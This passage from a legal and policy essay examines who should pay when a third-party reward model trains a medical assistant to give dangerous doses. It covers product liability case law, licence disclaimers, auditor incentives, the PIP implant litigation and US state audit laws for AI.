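Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling will reach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) sees it as confirmation that courts now look at what software does and how its makers designed it, instead of dismissing it as a service. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the novelty of the technology confused the judge. In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* still considered it unclear whether strict product liability would extend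 to language models. Google has continued to argue against product liability in a different case, telling a California court that it doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

A wrong dose could fall on either side of the line that the Florida judge drew. The integrator would call it an idea that model B expressed, while the patient would call it the result of a design that rewarded confidence over accuracy. The record of how the seller trained version 2.1 would support the patient. A court may soon consider a similar case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

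### Federal bills and disclaimers

Congress could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Senators from both parties have since pressed for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That effort mainly concerns cyberattacks and would do little for the patient. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

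For now, American sellers can quite easily protect themselves from liability to business customers. NVIDIA released its reward model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes the user responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. An integrator that accepts those terms would struggle to recover anything from the maker.

The patient never agreed to the licence, and American courts generally don't let such a disclaimer defeat an injured person's product liability claim. So a disclaimer mostly moves the final cost from the seller to the integrator, and has less effect on who can be sued. But in the many states that have limited or abolished joint liability, a patient may recover only part of the damages if one company has no money.

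### Can a constitution be a defective product?

A constitution is text, unlike version 2.1 and the classifier, which run on a computer. Courts have usually refused to treat the contents of a text as a product.

In the leading European case, the Austrian newspaper *Krone* published a column on herbal remedies that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours had a painful reaction and sued the publisher. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against her, reasoning that the advice was a service separate from the printed paper, so wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

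The new directive keeps this distinction. According to its recitals, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and the rules exclude e-books and the mere source code of software, for example. If the integrator cited *Krone* to defend model B, arguing that a recommended dose is also information, the argument should probably fail. The newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas model B's software produced the mistake, and the recitals expressly include AI systems in the rules.

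A US federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, partly because strict liability could discourage people from publishing. It also found that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy unless it chooses to take one on.

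Flight charts are the main exception. In 1981 the same court upheld a finding that a chart published by Jeppesen was defective, in a case about a plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Two drawings on the chart appeared to have the same scale, but one covered 3 miles and the other 15. Four years later, in *Brocklesby v. United States*, the court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. The judges in *Winter* explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one. They added that software might also count as a product if it fails to do its job.

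A constitution has features of both. People can read it and disagree with it, as they can with a book. But when a developer has a model generate thousands of training examples from the text, nobody weighs each rule before the model applies it, which is closer to how a pilot follows a chart. The comparison with charts works best for a text written as detailed instructions for a machine, and less well for OpenAI's Model Spec, which is mainly for human readers.

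A patient could also argue under the European directive that a constitution in model B's instructions is a defective component, even though the same text on a website is only information. The directive defines a *component* as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product, and it doesn't clearly require the item to be a product itself. But the recitals state that product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files. A court would probably give the recitals more weight, at least for a document that anyone may copy without asking.

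The *Garcia* ruling supports the same conclusion. The judge thought that Google would not be a component supplier if Character.AI had only used similar technology that Google had made public, and compared this to generic drug makers copying another company's label. An integrator that downloads Anthropic's constitution is in much the same position as those drug makers.

So a constitution's author will usually be safe from product liability, but the integrator won't be. The integrator is liable for model B whatever it used to train the model, just as Jeppesen was liable for a chart based on the government's mistake. The author could still face other claims, for example if it sold the text to a hospital and promised that doctors had checked the medical sections.

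### Should the seller or the integrator pay?

Lawyers and economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In the invented case, who that is depends on how many companies use version 2.1.

Suppose the seller had asked pharmacists to check the 1,200 ranked pairs about medicines, at five minutes each. That would have taken 100 hours. The integrator could have had them read model B's answers instead. If 1% of the answers about medicines recommended dangerous doses, 300 answers would have been enough to find at least one with about 95% probability:

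$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 95\%$$

At a minute per answer, that takes five hours. With a single customer, the integrator's check takes much less time than the seller's, which takes 100 hours. Once customers have trained more than 20 models with version 2.1, the seller's check takes less time than all the separate checks together. If only one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, each integrator would need to read about 3,000 answers, which takes 50 hours, and the seller's check would save time from the third model on.

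The best argument for making the seller pay is that it can correct the ranked answers once for everyone, while integrators can't find the fault by looking at the weights. But the seller doesn't choose the target model, the prompts or λ. If it had to pay for every injury, it would be insuring decisions it never saw, and a small firm might refuse to sell to anyone whose users could ask about medicines. Correcting the ranked answers also wouldn't guarantee that model B was safe, because model B could have learned dangerous doses elsewhere.

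Making only the integrator pay keeps liability simple. The integrator is the last to test the model, deals with the users, and can include the cost of insurance in its price. However, a seller that never pays has less reason to hire the pharmacists. The integrator could try to correct that through the contract, but a small company may have little bargaining power, and the licence for a free component is not negotiable.

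If both companies are liable, the patient is more likely to be paid, and both have a reason to check. Critics of joint liability reply that each company may leave the checking to the other, and that both will buy insurance against the same accident and spend money arguing about their shares. Clear conditions of use would reduce these problems. The companies could agree in advance on rules such as these, which would affect only how they divide the compensation between them, not the patient's claim.

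| What went wrong | Who bears most of the final cost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1 rewards wrong doses, and the seller concealed that raters had not checked them | Seller | The integrator had no warning |
| Version 2.1 rewards wrong doses, and the integrator ignored a clear warning to test for them | Integrator | A few hours of reading would have exposed the problem |
| The integrator set λ below the certified minimum, and the fault disappears at the minimum | Integrator | Its own setting caused the harm |
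| The integrator used a general constitution without adding guidelines on medicines | Integrator | The text openly left those details to others |
| The classifier missed a wrong dose that its seller had promised to catch | Classifier's seller | The integrator relied on a specific claim |

In the invented case, the integrator should bear the larger share of the cost because it could have prevented the harm most easily. It alone had model B, it could see from the record that nobody had checked the doses, and it could have noticed that the answers were dangerous without understanding why version 2.1 scored them highly. The seller should bear some of the cost because it knew that the data included medical questions and that its raters were not checking the facts. Its share should grow if other integrators report the same fault and it keeps selling version 2.1 unchanged.

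## Can the certifier be trusted, and is it liable when it is wrong?

In the invented case, the certifier did honest work and reported it accurately. Real certifiers have a reason to be less careful, because sellers usually choose and pay them. A certifier that fails too many reward models may lose customers to a more lenient one. Integrators and patients would benefit from a strict test, but they have no say in who carries it out.

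A lenient certifier should eventually suffer if buyers stop believing its certificates. Evidence from website seals suggests that this can take a long time.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

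Of the 924 certified sites, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4%. Among about 528,000 uncertified sites the figure was 2.5%. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

$$P(\text{seal}\mid\text{trustworthy})>P(\text{seal}\mid\text{untrustworthy})$$

The seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The pattern held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

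TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. One certified company, Direct Revenue, disguised its advertising software as a printer driver to prevent its removal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was approved. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If the worst sites are the most eager to apply, a certifier can turn some away and still approve a group that is worse than average.

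A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe never promised. The privacy seal didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors treated the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Buyers of a reward model could easily make the same mistake by reading a certificate of accuracy as a certificate of safety.

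TRUSTe's fees from the sites don't fully explain the result. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged its members, but it required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. Across the whole sample, BBBOnLine showed no sign of TRUSTe's problem, though three sites are too few to rule out luck. Its checks were slow, and it eventually closed the program to new applicants. TRUSTe continued, although its membership had been growing less trustworthy for years. Judged by their later behavior, none of its 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006.

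### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Factories could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost, despite rules that looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its right to work if it filed a false report.

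The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years on a trial involving 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
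- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

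Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. But the trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

Sellers of reward models could pay into a similar pool. Its managers would assign each seller a certifier at random from a qualified list, and have a second certifier repeat one test in five. If a repeat always exposed a false report, a certifier that falsified ten reports would have only an 11% chance of escaping:

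$$(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.11$$

If a full set of tests cost $100,000, the repeats would add $20,000 to the average fee.

Checking a reward model certifier's work is harder than rechecking a chimney, though, because two honest laboratories that each trained model A with version 2.1 could get different results by chance. The second certifier could instead score the same ranked pairs and reread the same 3,000 answers. This would be much cheaper and would expose invented results, but not a poor choice of test by the first certifier. Random assignment also requires several competent certifiers, and a new market may have only one or two. For free components, the integrators that use them would need to fund the pool, since volunteers are unlikely to pay.

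A very low price could be a simple warning sign. The modest set of relearning tests described earlier would cost about $57,600 in computing alone, so a certifier offering them for $5,000 would probably not be running them.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Liability gives a certifier a different reason to be careful, whoever pays its fee. The best-known European example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, and TÜV approved its quality system and implant design. From October 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month, so thousands of women turned to the certifier for compensation.

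One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice told the German courts that EU medical device law gives a notified body no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's records. But once the body has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the conditions under which patients can claim compensation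 from them to national law.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018. In a separate case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It awarded €3,000 to each claimant, and DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the number of women at more than 13,000.

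The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. It had hidden its purchases of the unapproved gel but had not falsified its records of the approved gel. TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated accounting, required only if it already had grounds for suspicion. The judges replied, in effect, that the mismatch itself was grounds for suspicion, because TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. A surprise visit would then have exposed the fraud, since PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

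The court quashed the award of damages because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the court also overturned a Versailles ruling that had rejected claims by more than 200 women in Sweden, and sent all the cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

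A certifier of reward models could face a similar mismatch. Suppose the seller of version 2.1 said that raters had ranked 300,000 pairs of answers, but the invoices the certifier saw covered only 100,000. The certifier would have good reason to ask who or what had ranked the rest. Complaints from integrators about dangerous doses would also be a warning sign. However, medical device law defined much of TÜV's duty. A private certifier of AI components would have no such statutory duties unless a legislature created them, so a court would have to rely on the certifier's contracts and the general law of negligence.

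Unannounced audits remain controversial even for medical devices. TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' trade association, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that a planned EU reform would largely abolish them. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping these audits, but the PIP case supports their argument.

### Shoes, pipes and hair dryers in American courts

American courts have dealt with certifiers case by case. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought shoes carrying the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She alleged that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal let her claim of negligent misrepresentation go ahead, reasoning that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit and so owed ordinary care to people who relied on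 the seal. The seal promised only a refund or a replacement, but the court said this did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

However, the judges rejected strict liability because Hearst had at most implied that it examined samples, so it shouldn't have to pay for a particular pair with a manufacturing defect. The patient in the invented case would likewise need to show that the certifier had been careless, whereas a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product may not require this.

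Many later cases rely on the *negligent undertaking* rule. Someone who agrees to provide a service that protects others and does it carelessly can be liable for the resulting physical harm. The claimant must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty owed to the injured person, or that somebody relied on the service.

In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group, Inc.* (1994), the defendant published a directory of approved plumbing products. It kept a defective pipe in the directory for 14 months after the first warning and eight months after tests had confirmed the problem, then removed it because the manufacturer hadn't paid its inspection fees. During those 14 months, a builder installed the pipe in a 384-unit apartment complex. The California Court of Appeal let the claim proceed because the defendant had undertaken to inspect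 manufacturers and remove those that broke its rules.

The most relevant case for a reused component is *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Dow Chemical had tested the toxicity of silicone years before anybody used it in breast implants. Dow Corning, which Dow Chemical partly owned, later cited those tests when it sought approval for its implants. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe. Similarly, the certifier of version 2.1 could argue that it tested model A and promised nothing about model B.

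Courts also look closely at which dangers a certifier tested for. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His heirs sued Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product tester. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal ruled for UL because it had tested the appliances for dangers such as fire, electric shock and sharp edges, and had never claimed to check them for asbestos. General statements about public safety on UL's website did not widen what it had undertaken to check. In 1967, by contrast, a federal court refused to dismiss a claim against UL over a fire extinguisher that exploded, because UL's tests were meant to prevent that kind of danger.

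### Duty, reliance and scope

The cases differ most in how they treat the injured person's reliance on the certificate.

| Case | Source of the duty | Role of reliance | Scope of the certifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, in France | Device law, and the general duty not to cause harm through fault | None in the finding of fault | Quality system and design, with a duty to follow up warning signs |
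| *Hanberry* | Hearst lent its reputation to the shoes for profit | The buyer relied on the seal | Samples of the shoe, not each pair |
| *FNS Mortgage* | The directory's publisher undertook to inspect and to remove bad products | The building contract required pipes that met the code | Whether the pipe met the plumbing code |
| *Artiglio* | None for implants | The court didn't need to decide | The toxicity of silicone |
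| *Dekens* | None for asbestos | The court didn't need to decide | Dangers such as fire, shock and sharp edges |

The patient in the invented case might have a claim even though they had never heard of the certificate and so did not rely on it. The rule on negligent misrepresentation that the *Hanberry* court cited also covers people put in danger when somebody else reasonably relies on false information. The patient could argue that the integrator chose version 2.1 because of the certificate and that the certifier should have expected users of the finished assistant to be at risk.

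That still requires the certificate to be false. The certifier said that five training runs with model A produced no dangerous dose in 3,000 answers. This was true, so a court following *Artiglio* or *Dekens* would probably not hold the certifier liable. If the certifier had called version 2.1 safe to train with, the patient would have a much better case.

The threat of liability encourages certifiers to promise less. This is partly good, since a narrow, accurate certificate is better than a broad one that nobody can support. But a certifier could also protect itself by excluding the most important dangers. A certificate for a medical reward model that excluded wrong doses would limit the certifier's liability but be of little use to anyone else. To prevent this, the standard would have to list the dangers that every certificate must cover.

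### Should a certificate protect the company that holds it?

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a certificate should protect the company that obtains it. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence, known as a *safe harbour*, in some injury cases if an approved body had certified their model. The alternative is to leave liability law as it is and let courts treat the certificate as one piece of evidence.

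Supporters of a safe harbour argue that it gives companies a strong reason to accept outside checks that they could otherwise refuse. They add that a small seller would know in advance what it has to do, rather than learning it from a jury after an accident. Opponents reply that a company protected from lawsuits has less reason to look for dangers that the test missed.

If certification protects a seller from liability, its effect on safety depends largely on what the certificate requires. Suppose the seller of version 2.1 expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages. Having pharmacists check its ranked answers would cost $6,000 and prevent three quarters of the harm. Under ordinary liability, the seller would probably pay for the check, because it would save $15,000 in damages. If a certificate based only on accuracy protected the seller from all liability, the check would save it nothing. But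 if the certificate required the check, the seller would spend the $6,000 to avoid the full $20,000 in damages.

A safe harbour works best when experts already know which precautions matter. They mostly don't know this for reward models, because good results with one target model are weak evidence that a reward model will work well with the next.

Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a certified seller had taken reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. If this halved the patient's chance of winning, the check would still save the seller $7,500 and be worth paying for. Supporters of stronger protection could object that sellers would still face expensive trials, which is the uncertainty they wanted to remove.

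Edelman's findings also suggest that the riskiest sellers may be the first to apply for legal protection, because they have the most to gain from it. Certifiers would be selling that protection, which is worth much more than a seal, so sellers would look for the most lenient certifier. Assigning certifiers at random from a pool would stop sellers from shopping around. The riskiest sellers could still apply, so the tests would have to be good enough to catch them.

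Leaving liability law unchanged also has drawbacks. A seller might avoid certification, partly because a detailed record of known faults could help a claimant. Supporters of ordinary liability can reply that customers and insurers could insist on a certificate without any change in the law. Edelman himself proposed extending liability to certifiers for their worst mistakes if they had failed to take reasonable care.

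In the PIP case, patients sought compensation from the certifier because the manufacturer had no money. A safe harbour could similarly prevent a patient from getting compensation from the seller, even if the seller is rich. If the law protected the certifier too, the integrator might be the only company left to sue. Legislators could require protected sellers to pay into a compensation fund, but then the protection would be worth less to them.

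The weaker presumption is the most defensible choice for components at present, if it is limited to the dangers and conditions of use that the certifier tested. A seller who hides relevant facts or ignores a credible warning should lose it. Even this limited presumption would not apply to claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive, where certification is not a defence.

### Audit laws and the companies they cover

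In 2026 American lawmakers concentrated instead on who should check the developers of the most advanced AI models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises the new measures. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of them.

- Illinois's SB 315 requires these developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results.
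- Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a law for licensing auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027.
- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors.

In 2023, the federal agency NIST released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to the Transparency Coalition, state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for standards that companies would have to meet.

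The coalition compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the company accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the fear of losing its reputation had not stopped Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts.

Licences and registers would help keep out incompetent auditors, which is also the purpose of accreditation. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified and had suitable degrees, and their reports were unreliable until the trial changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. A state that licenses AI auditors should therefore also consider paying them from a shared pool and rechecking their work without warning.

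Auditors also need reliable tests, because an auditor's independence does not improve a poor one. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy warn that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The new state laws cover companies or whole models. The seller of version 2.1 might be a firm with nine employees that has never trained an advanced model, so the Illinois audit duty would not apply to it. Legislators could reach such sellers through their customers by requiring developers to list the reward models, specifications and classifiers they obtained from others, with a hash for each. Developers would also have to include access for their auditors in their contracts with suppliers. California's register might already cover people who test reward models,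 depending on how regulators interpret "AI audit".

The audits would also need to cover different things. Illinois's law focuses on catastrophic risks, but a component can cause serious harm one patient at a time. A report on a finished model would be hard for the next buyer to use, because it would combine the effects of the reward model with those of the starting model, the prompts and λ. A useful report on a component would have to name the exact version and describe the settings, and somebody would have to repeat the training with other target models.

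Finally, auditors would need a duty to pass on warnings. An auditor who found that model B recommended dangerous doses would normally tell only the integrator that hired them, not the seller or the certifier of version 2.1.
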